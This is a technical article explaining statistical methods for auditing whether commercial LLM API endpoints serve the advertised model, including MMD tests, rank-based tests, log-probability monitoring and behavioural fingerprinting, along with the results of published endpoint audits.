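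*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a two-sample test. The evaluator chooses a distribution of prompts, a maximum answer length and the sampling settings, then collects N prompt-answer pairs from the reference and N from the endpoint. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt in the distribution, the reference and the endpoint give each possible answer with the same probability. Rejecting it shows that the two differ on these prompts, but doesn't identify the model behind the endpoint.

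### Why scores and exact matches are not enough

Audits usually compare an endpoint's accuracy with the reference's on a short-answer benchmark, often at temperature zero. At that setting, the test checks only which token is most likely at each step. If the reference has a 70% probability of answering "yes" and the endpoint has 55%, both will answer "yes" every time. The overall score can also stay the same when individual results change, as when an endpoint fails five questions it used to pass and passes five it used to fail. Many tasks, such as conversation, also have no correct answer to score.

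Counting exact matches between answers works poorly when the answers are long, because even an unchanged model rarely gives the same long answer twice. Gao and colleagues tried such a test on a version of Llama-3 8B whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it detected the compression 5% of the time, while a test that gives credit for partial matches detected it 93% of the time.

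### Maximum mean discrepancy

The better test starts from a kernel, a function k(y, y′) that measures how similar two answers are. If the endpoint serves a different model, its answers should resemble the reference's answers less than answers from a single source resemble each other. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the gap. For one prompt, let y and y′ be independent answers from the reference P, and w and w′ independent answers from the endpoint Q. Then

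$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,w)]$$

The formula comes from an ordinary squared distance. Each answer y corresponds to a list of numbers φ(y), its features, and the kernel multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results: k(y, y′) = φ(y)·φ(y′). Let μ_P and μ_Q be the average features of answers from the reference and from the endpoint. The squared distance between these averages is

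$$\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2 = \mu_P\cdot\mu_P + \mu_Q\cdot\mu_Q - 2\,\mu_P\cdot\mu_Q$$

Because y and y′ are independent, μ_P·μ_P equals the expected value of φ(y)·φ(y′), which is the first term of the MMD. The other two terms follow in the same way. With several prompts, the evaluator computes the MMD separately for each prompt, comparing only answers to that prompt, and then averages the results.

Take a prompt with a one-token answer. The reference answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while the endpoint splits 50/50. Let the kernel be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they do not:

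| Pair of answers | Probability of a match |
|---|---|
| Both from the reference | 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 |
| Both from the endpoint | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
| One from each | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50 |

The discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. It is also the sum of the squared differences in probability, 0.2² + 0.2².

#### From a discrepancy to a p-value

The evaluator has only samples, so they estimate each expected value by averaging over pairs of sampled answers, without pairing any answer with itself. The estimate is right on average but can fall below zero. For example, if ten answers from the reference split 7 to 3 and ten from the endpoint split 5 to 5, the estimate is −0.02.

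A permutation test on the pooled answers gives the p-value. In this example, 65% of the possible splits produce a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one, so there is no evidence of a difference. With 100 answers from each source in the same proportions, the estimate is 0.07 and the p-value is about 0.6%.

An evaluator who can sample freely from the reference can instead draw both groups from it many times and record how large the discrepancy gets by chance. Gao and colleagues used this method for their main experiments and found that permutation gave similar power.

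Ten answers to one prompt provide little evidence, but combining results across prompts provides more. If the reference splits 70/30 on each of 25 prompts and the endpoint splits 50/50, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference about 75% of the time with ten answers per prompt from each source.

#### Comparing longer answers

For longer answers, Gao and colleagues recommend a kernel based on the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. The kernel counts the positions at which they agree:

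$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

where y_i is the token in position i, L is the maximum length, and the software pads shorter answers with a special token. The resulting discrepancy adds up the one-token calculation over all positions:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v}\big(P(y_i=v)-Q(y_i=v)\big)^2$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. This form explains why the test needs so few samples. It has to estimate only how often each token appears in each position, not the probability of every complete answer.

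The test can miss some differences between the two distributions. If the reference writes "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and the endpoint writes "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability, the discrepancy is zero even though the two never give the same answer, because each word is equally common in its position at both. Other kernels can detect any difference given enough samples, but in the experiments they usually needed many more.

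### How much the test detects

Gao and colleagues measured power by asking models to continue short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, at temperature 1 and for up to 50 tokens. They compared the full-precision weights with versions that a provider might serve instead. Some versions were quantized, storing each weight with fewer bits. Others were watermarked, with a slight bias in word choice that lets the provider recognise its own text later. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%.

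That median covers a wide range, as these results for six models show:

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

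The test flagged Gemma-2 9B with 8-bit weights no more often than it flagged an unchanged model. It was also weak at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, and improved only slowly with more samples. Missing the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit weights matters little for most purposes, since 16-bit weights are commonly accepted for serving models.

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, was easier to detect. After one pass through 1,000 examples (42 training steps), the test detected a change in Llama-3 8B more than half the time, even when the examples were about programming and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A fixed set of ordinary prompts can therefore reveal a change made for an unrelated purpose, although a small or deliberately hidden change might still go undetected.

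These figures apply when the evaluator sees tokens. Many endpoints return only text, so the evaluator has to compare characters, which lowers the test's power. For Llama-3 8B with 4-bit weights, power dropped from 93% to 38%, but increasing the sample to 50 answers per prompt raised it to 100%. It is easier to detect that the model has been replaced entirely. Even when comparing characters with ten answers per prompt, the test always distinguished models from different families, while its power for pairs of Llama models ranged from 53% to 100%.

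### The audit of Llama endpoints in 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine, so an endpoint had to differ from both to count as different. They tested at the 1% level, repeated each test on ten samples, and failed an endpoint if at least half of the repeats rejected the null hypothesis.

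Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. The endpoints from Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra, Replicate and Together AI all passed. Percy Liang, one of the auditors, co-founded Together AI, and the paper states that no provider learned of the results before publication.

The count of 11 depends somewhat on the cut-off. Two of the failures had rejection rates of 58% and 59%, while one endpoint passed at 48%. Most of the other failures were clear, and some differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Its answers were also less varied. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, it repeatedly gave the same publisher and year, while Meta's weights gave several. A lower temperature than the auditors requested or a change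 to the weights could explain this.

A pass was weaker evidence because accepting two references made the audit less sensitive. In trials with a known 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B, the audit never flagged it, so any endpoint that passed for that model could have been serving 8-bit weights. The results are also more than two years old and are not evidence of what these companies serve today.

### The rank-based uniformity test

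A dishonest provider could recognise an audit that sends the same unusual prompts again and again, and route those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once and works with ordinary user requests. For each prompt, the evaluator does the following:

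1. Collect one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the reference model.
2. Score every answer by how unexpected its tokens are to the reference model. At each position, the model sorts its vocabulary from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer whose five tokens have the ranks 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2 scores (log 3 + log 2)/5, or 0.36.
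3. Record the share of the reference answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random.

Suppose the reference model's answers to a prompt are ranked from most to least likely under that model. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking, so over many prompts the share of reference answers ranked ahead of it should be uniform between 0 and 1. One share of 0.97 would be unremarkable. If 30 out of 100 were above 0.9, where about ten should be, the endpoint would be giving too many answers that are unlikely under the reference model.

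The Cramér–von Mises test checks the whole distribution of shares at once. With n prompts, let r_i be the i-th smallest share, and let u_i = (i − ½)/n be where that share would fall if all of them were evenly spaced. The test statistic is

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-u_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

A large value of ω² means that the shares are too far from uniform.

The test requires far more access to the reference than MMD does. The evaluator must run the genuine model locally, generate 100 answers to every prompt and read the rank of every token. This rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT. In return, the evaluator needs to send the endpoint only one request per prompt.

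Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with 100 requests to the endpoint each, on real user prompts. They varied the share of requests that went to a substitute model from 0 to 100% and averaged the power over that range:

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
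| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |

Both tests used the 5% level, so an average near 5% means that a test detected essentially nothing. The rank-based test did better than MMD on all three 4-bit models, but neither was good at detecting 8-bit weights. When the substitute was the same model with a hidden system prompt that encouraged it to break its rules, the rank-based test averaged 86–90% and MMD averaged 75–82%.

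The rank-based test had some advantages in this comparison besides its statistic. It used 100 different prompts, while MMD used ten prompts with ten answers each, and Gao and colleagues had found that MMD gains power with more prompts. The rank-based test also drew on 10,000 local answers. The comparison is fair for an evaluator who pays only for requests to the endpoint, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from the ranks themselves.

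The rank-based test has a clearer advantage when a difference is trivial. In a check of commercial endpoints, MMD flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. MMD's kernel, which compares characters position by position, therefore found few matches. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

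#### When only some requests go to another model

A provider that substitutes another model for one request in ten saves less money than one that does so for every request, but is much harder to catch. If the endpoint answers a share ρ of requests with a substitute R and the rest with the genuine model P, the average features move a fraction ρ of the way from P to R. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks to ρ² times its value under full substitution. In the one-token example, sending 10% of requests to the 50/50 model changes the split from 70/30 to 68/32, and the discrepancy falls from 0.08 to 0.0008.

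*API-TAIL* (2026) tested this case with 200 requests per audit. With each test's threshold set to allow for the various settings that honest providers use, neither MMD nor the rank-based test ever detected a 10% substitution. The paper's own method looks for individual answers that remain very unlikely under the genuine model even after adjusting for the endpoint's apparent temperature. On short answers, it detected 10% substitution 33% of the time when an older Qwen model replaced a newer one of the same size, and 89% of the time when a Gemma model that is smaller when running replaced its sibling. Like the rank-based test, this method needs the genuine model's weights.

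### Tracking an endpoint through its token probabilities

An evaluator of a closed model has no reference weights, but can save the endpoint's answers on the day of the evaluation and compare later answers with them. The comparison shows whether the endpoint has changed since then. It cannot show that the endpoint was serving the advertised model that day, which is why *KBF* (2026), a paper on verifying models sold through intermediaries, leaves such methods out of its comparison.

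Monitoring means repeating the test every day or every hour, so the cost of each test matters more than in a single audit. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced this cost by using the token probabilities that some endpoints return with the text. These give more information than the sampled token alone because they also show how likely the model was to pick other tokens.

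Their method sends a prompt consisting of the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests because of the rounding effects that cause variation at temperature zero. The evaluator therefore repeats the request on both dates and averages the log probability of each token. If ā_i and b̄_i are the averages for token i on the first and second dates, and m different tokens appeared in the lists, the test statistic is

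$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\bar a_i - \bar b_i|$$

When a token is missing from one of the lists, the method assigns it the lowest value in that list. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

To measure how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They fine-tuned some versions, removed weights from others or added random noise. They then computed the probability that the test statistic is larger for a changed model than for an unchanged one, where 50% is no better than chance:

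| Method | Changed model scores higher | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| MMD with the Hamming kernel | 67.0% | $146 |

The log-probability method could detect even a single step of fine-tuning. The algebra questions did surprisingly well for a benchmark, probably because the comparison used the accuracy on each question rather than the total score, so gains and losses could not cancel out. The 95% intervals for the two methods overlap. The stronger argument for the log-probability method is its cost, which is lower by a factor of over 2,000.

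#### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 |
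| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed a particular one. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nobody outside these companies knows what caused the changes.

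The researchers reported a change only when the test statistic exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations and was also above 1.0, which corresponds to a typical token becoming about 2.7 times more or less likely. The live results therefore can't show whether changes as small as a step of fine-tuning occurred, and the true number of changes was probably higher than the number reported.

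Even at the reported rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, an endpoint would have about a 19% chance of changing within three months of an evaluation. The rate is an average over very different providers and covers only endpoints that return probabilities.

The method's main weakness is that it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned. A provider can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output per request. Checking only the first token can also miss a change that appears only later in an answer, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

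### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the answers. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

At a low temperature, a tiny change in the scores can break such a tie. Suppose that two tokens have equal scores and a small update raises one of them by 0.01. By the softmax formula, its probability relative to the other becomes 1/(1 + exp(−0.01/T)):

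| Temperature | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

Detecting this update would take hundreds of thousands of samples at temperature 1, but only a handful at 0.001. On an ordinary prompt, where one token is much more likely than the others, lowering the temperature instead hides the update, because the model gives the same token before and after it.

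Exact ties should almost never occur between real numbers, but limited precision rounds nearby scores to the same value, and variation in serving tips near-ties one way or the other. The search for them is simple:

1. Send many one-token prompts to the endpoint three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Choose five of these prompts and sample each 50 times to record how the answers normally split.
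3. At each later check, sample each of the five prompts three times and compare the split with the recorded one.

The method computes the total variation distance for each prompt, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in token shares, and averages it over the prompts. Using several prompts matters because each gets only three samples. If a prompt still splits evenly between two tokens, all three answers would agree 25% of the time by chance. That would happen on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time.

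In tests on nine open models, B3IT scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one 90% of the time, and a year of hourly checks cost $2.20. A version of the MMD test adapted to temperature zero did so 61% of the time at a similar cost, and reaching 88% cost $67 a year. After a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's rate was still 87%.

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints serving 78 models. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after trying more prompts and allowing some models to reason first. They chose mostly cheap endpoints, so the share could differ for the most capable models. Some of those no longer accept a temperature setting, which would prevent B3IT from working as designed. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model, so the search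 has to start again for each model and probably after each major change.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change coincided with an entry in Together AI's public changelog, in which the company announced that it would redirect requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different model. Two others, on endpoints for a DeepSeek model, may reflect a similar replacement. The changelog entry is better confirmation than the earlier study obtained, but it covers only one of the eight changes.

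A fault that affects only some requests would be much harder to find this way. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, two or three of the 15 requests in one B3IT check would have been affected.

### Stability Monitor

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor that uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so it needs no search for border inputs. Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests. The system turns the first token of each answer into a list of numbers and compares two fingerprints by the energy distance:

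$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

where X and X′ come from one fingerprint and Y and Y′ from the other. This is close to the MMD, with distances in place of similarities and the signs reversed to match. A permutation test gives a p-value for each new fingerprint against a baseline, and a sequential method combines the p-values until the evidence is strong enough to report a change.

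In trials on a local server, the system detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit weights at the first fingerprint after each change. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms, but there were too few trials to put a tight upper bound on the false alarm rate.

In November 2025, the system monitored several providers of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It flagged nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint as a change, and none of Moonshot's own. The following month, it reported a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to different hardware after a machine failed.

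### When a detectable difference matters

Parasail's move was a real change in the endpoint, but it did not necessarily affect anything a user would care about. The same is true of a single step of fine-tuning. A p-value does not distinguish such changes from important ones, because it depends on the sample size as well as the size of the change.

The discrepancy itself is a better guide, but only a rough one. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of Llama versions and endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. A straight-line fit had an R² of 0.392, meaning that it accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy differences.

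The results for Llama-3.1 8B on 20 HumanEval tasks show how far the two can diverge. The rejection rate is the share of repeated tests in which the answers differed significantly from those of both references:

| Version or endpoint | Accuracy | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit reference | 67% | 10% |
| 16-bit reference | 39% | 2% |
| Azure | 72% | 29% |
| Fireworks | 68% | 100% |
| Amazon | 52% | 100% |
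| Groq | 26% | 98% |
| Perplexity | 6% | 100% |

Fireworks and Perplexity both failed every test, but Fireworks' accuracy was within a point of the 32-bit reference, while Perplexity could solve almost none of the tasks. The rejection rates alone were not enough to distinguish these cases.

The accuracies of the two references differ by 28 points, which is more than the gap between the 32-bit reference and Amazon's endpoint. Lower precision made no difference to the accuracy of Llama-3 8B, so the gap between the references may have some other cause. The audit would have passed an endpoint that matched either reference, so passing it did not guarantee an accuracy close to that of the 32-bit weights.

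Two endpoints with a large discrepancy can also have nearly the same score because there are many ways to fail. Perplexity's endpoint and a 4-bit version of the same model both solved almost none of the tasks, but their answers were very different because one wrote incorrect code and the other produced nonsense.

An evaluator who cares about one behaviour can build it into the test. If the kernel's only feature is 1 when the judge finds the behaviour in an answer and 0 when it does not, the MMD for a prompt becomes the squared difference between the two sources' per-prompt probabilities of the behaviour. Differences in wording, formatting or spacing then have no effect unless they change the verdict. However, this test needs a much larger sample. A few hundred answers from each source are often enough to detect a change in the text, but distinguishing behaviour rates of 3% and 5% takes about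 1,500 independent outputs from each. It therefore makes sense to monitor the endpoint with the more sensitive test of the text, and to measure the behaviour again when that test detects a change.

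## Identifying which model is answering

A two-sample test can show that an endpoint has changed since the evaluation, but not which model it serves now. To identify the model, an evaluator can compare the endpoint's answers with behavioural fingerprints, which are records of how known models tend to answer chosen prompts.

An evaluator may want to answer any of three questions about identity:

- **Are two endpoints the same?** A two-sample test, such as one based on maximum mean discrepancy, answers this without naming either model.
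- **Is this the model the provider claims?** Verification compares the endpoint with one fingerprint and accepts the claim if the two are close enough.
- **Which known model is this?** Identification compares the endpoint with many fingerprints and picks the best match.

Two hosts of the same model may fail a sensitive two-sample test because they store its weights at different precisions, even though the outputs of both are closer to that model's than to any other model's.

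Asking a model for its name is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found only one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, that gave its exact version. SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind as its developer. Such mistakes usually happen because developers train models on text that other models wrote. A provider can also supply a false name in the system prompt.

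### Fingerprints, watermarks and planted triggers

A fingerprint relies on traits a model already has, while a watermark is a signal someone adds on purpose. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of both, uses this distinction to sort out confused terminology. Some watermarks mark text through a slight bias in word choice that anyone with the secret key can test for. Others mark the model itself, which its owner trains to give a particular response to a secret trigger so that they can recognise a stolen copy.

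Many papers call these planted triggers "fingerprints", but the survey counts them as watermarks because the owner plants them. Outside evaluators cannot plant anything in a closed model, so they need fingerprints in the strict sense. A planted trigger would also be a poor check on whether a test result still applies. Owners want triggers to survive further training, so a correct response to one would not show that the model still behaves as it did in the evaluation.

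### One-word answers

Parikh identifies models from their one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet". Models mostly give the same few answers, but a model that gives an unusual answer tends to repeat it. For example, a model that answers "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, when most others answer "lavender" will probably give that answer again.

The profile of each model contains eight answers to each of 96 questions, sampled at temperature 1. To identify an endpoint, the evaluator asks it some of the questions and scores every known model on the answers. Each answer adds this amount to a model's score:

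$$\log\frac{k+0.1}{N+0.1V}$$

Here N is the number of answers to that question in the model's profile, and k is how many of them match the endpoint's answer. V is the number of different answers to the question across all the models, plus one. The method picks the model with the highest total.

Suppose model A answered "petrichor" in 6 of 8 samples, model B never did, and V is 20. If the endpoint answers "petrichor", the fraction is 6.1/10, or 0.61, for A and 0.1/10, or 0.01, for B. This reply favours A by a factor of 61. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying these factors. If the next reply is one that A gave twice and B five times, it favours B by a factor of 5.1/2.1, or about 2.4, and A's lead falls to a factor of about 25.

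The added 0.1 is called a pseudocount. Without it, a single reply that B had never given would rule B out, however well B matched all the others. A pseudocount that is too large hides real differences. With a pseudocount of 1, "petrichor" would favour A by a factor of only 7. In Parikh's tests, 0.01 and 0.1 worked equally well, while 1 lowered accuracy by about five points.

To measure accuracy, Parikh held out two of the eight answers to each question and built the profiles from the other six. With 94 models, a random guess would be right 1.1% of the time.

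| Questions | Exact model, one answer each | Exact model, two answers each | Correct family, one answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 100% |

Forty questions asked once identify the model slightly more often than twenty asked twice. Choosing good questions also helps. With two answers to each question, ten selected questions identified the model 81% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. The selection is not very stable, however. When Parikh repeated the selection on the other half of the data, only four of the first ten questions were the same.

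The scoring rule strongly affects accuracy. On the 66 questions that every model had answered eight times, the likelihood score identified 92% of models from forty answers. Counting matches with each model's most common answer identified 76%, and comparing the distributions of answers identified 65%. Counting matches ignores the rare answers that best distinguish a model, and comparing distributions suffers because one or two answers per question are too few to estimate a distribution.

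#### Other days, other hosts and system prompts

The held-out answers came from the same collection runs as the profiles, which could make the method look more accurate than it is. Parikh therefore questioned 14 of the models again on a later day, asking 31 questions twice each, and identified them among all 94 models 98% of the time. Their most common answers matched the original ones from weeks to three months earlier on 89% of questions. Two halves of a single day's samples matched on 84%, so there was no sign of drift, although this measure would miss small changes.

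Parikh also sent questions to ten models on a second host, DeepInfra, under random code names, and recorded the guesses before looking at the key. All ten guesses were right when the method used every question, and eight were right when it used only the best twenty questions. The 95% interval for ten out of ten runs from 69% to 100%, so the result is weaker evidence than a perfect score suggests. The profiles may also have included some answers from DeepInfra, because Parikh collected the answers through OpenRouter, which sometimes sends requests there.

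The system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." reduced accuracy by 6 to 9 points, depending on the number of answers, and "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." reduced it by 9 to 16. Collecting more answers made up for much of the loss. With 31 questions asked four times each, the method still identified the models 91% to 94% of the time. A longer system prompt that tells the model how to answer might reduce accuracy further, but Parikh did not test one.

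A newer method, described in *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), needs only one request, which asks the model for 294 integers between 1 and 355, chosen on instinct. A classifier then uses how often each number appears and the order of the numbers. It identified the right model among 51 in 92.7% of cases from one answer, and in 97.1% from four. The researchers collected at least 42 answers from every model and trained the classifier on about 70% of them. The test answers came from the same collection, so these figures do not measure the method's accuracy with a new host or system prompt.

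### Verifying a claimed model

When a provider names the model, the evaluator only has to decide whether to believe the claim. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tested a way to check such claims on 165 models, using ten short tasks, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Most models answered each of the 40 combinations of task and language 30 times at temperature 1, with reasoning switched off. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times when asked for a number in English, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47.

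Bruckner measures how far apart two models are on one combination by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of answer a for the two models, and M(a) is the average of the two shares, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\frac12\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always answers 42 and the other splits evenly between 42 and 47, the result is 0.31. The distance between two fingerprints is the average result over the 40 combinations. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's samples, which differ only by chance, and 0.463 between different models.

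Verification accepts the claim if the distance is below a threshold. A low threshold rejects many genuine endpoints, and a high one accepts many impostors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine endpoints rejected equals the share of impostors accepted. Bruckner found a rate of 7.3%, from 165 genuine comparisons and 27,060 comparisons between different models. At that threshold, the test would reject about 12 of the genuine pairs and accept nearly 2,000 of the pairs of different models. The rate was 10.6% with eight combinations instead of 40, and 23.3% with one.

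The equal error rate is useful for comparing methods, but the threshold at which it is measured is often a poor choice for an audit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model. At that threshold, the test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 of the 950 genuine ones, so 60% of the flagged endpoints would be genuine. An auditor could lower that share by retesting every flagged endpoint with new samples.

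Real audits may also be harder than these trials. Bruckner's impostors were all the other models in the collection, most of them unrelated to the claimed one, whereas a provider trying to save money might substitute a smaller model from the same family. Both samples in each genuine pair came from the same period and the same mix of providers. In the main trials, a genuine pair was closer than an impostor pair 97% of the time, compared with 88% when the reference fingerprint came from a different provider.

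The method also excludes models whose reasoning cannot be switched off, and these now include some of the most capable models. Parikh's profiles use each model's default reasoning setting, so they can cover GPT-6 Astra.

#### Families and relatives

Bruckner also tested whether fingerprints reveal a model's family, by leaving each model out in turn and assigning it to the family of its nearest neighbour. This was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. The test included 17 models from unrelated developers, labelled "other", and the method classified only one of them correctly. Without them, accuracy is about 66%. Parikh's accuracy for families was 96%, but the known models in that test included the one that was answering.

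Further training can erase a model's resemblance to the one it was built from. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but the Nemotron model's answers are closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Fingerprints can also suggest a relationship that nobody has announced. The company Writer presents Palmyra X5 as an in-house model and has not said which other model, if any, it started from. Bruckner measured a distance of 0.141 between Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, about the same as between two halves of one model's samples, and Parikh found that each was the other's nearest neighbour. These results are good evidence that the two models answer alike, but they don't prove that Writer built Palmyra X5 from Qwen3.

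### Which differences should count

Early fingerprinting methods were designed to identify a model regardless of its settings. LLMmap sends eight crafted queries, including a question about who created the model, a harmful request whose refusal may have distinctive wording, and a sentence that mixes languages. Pasquini and colleagues chose queries whose answers differ between models but stay similar when the system prompt or sampling settings change. They trained a classifier on simulated applications with many such settings, and it identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

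*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMmap on models whose weights had been edited to disable refusals, and LLMmap generally identified them as the originals. This suits an attacker who wants to know which model an application uses, or an owner looking for stolen copies. But it can mislead a safety evaluator, because a refusal rate measured on the original would not apply to the edited model.

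FLIPS instead treats every combination of weights and settings as a separate instance. It prompts the model for a random sequence of 500 symbols, each one of two words such as "car" and "sun", and computes 57 statistics, including how often the sequence switches between the words. A classifier then uses these statistics to identify the instance. The test covered 237 instances of 25 open models. The instances differed in temperature, system prompt or weight precision, and a few had refusals disabled. With 32 requests, FLIPS identified the right instance 77% of the time. A version of LLMmap that the researchers retrained for this task reached at most 33%.

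FLIPS hardly ever misidentified the underlying model. Most of its errors came from confusing two system prompts or two levels of precision on the same model. Higher temperatures also made instances harder to recognise, with the success rate falling from 98% at a temperature of 0.4 to 71.5% at 1.0.

These are corrected figures. The original abstract of *FLIPS* reported 96% accuracy, which Parikh's paper still quotes. Some of the statistics are undefined for certain sequences, and the first version of the code filled each gap with the instance's average over the training and test data combined. The same value therefore appeared in both sets, and the classifier could use it to identify the instance. Without this leak, the original method's accuracy with eight requests fell from 96% to 25%. The revised method reaches 60% with eight requests.

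An unknown temperature also complicates methods meant to identify only the checkpoint. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *DistDNA* that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 changed a model's fingerprint slightly more, on average, than replacing the model with another from its family. They therefore keep eight fingerprints of each checkpoint, collected at different sampling settings, and match each test sample to the checkpoint with the closest fingerprint. With four answers to each of 20 prompts, this method identified the correct checkpoint out of 115 for 81% of test samples, and a trained classifier raised the figure to 90%.

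### Identifying the model inside a coding agent

A coding agent works through a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The harness changes what the model reads and writes, so a fingerprint taken by questioning the model directly may no longer match. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested LLMmap inside three harnesses, where it picked the correct model out of 24 only 45% to 57% of the time.

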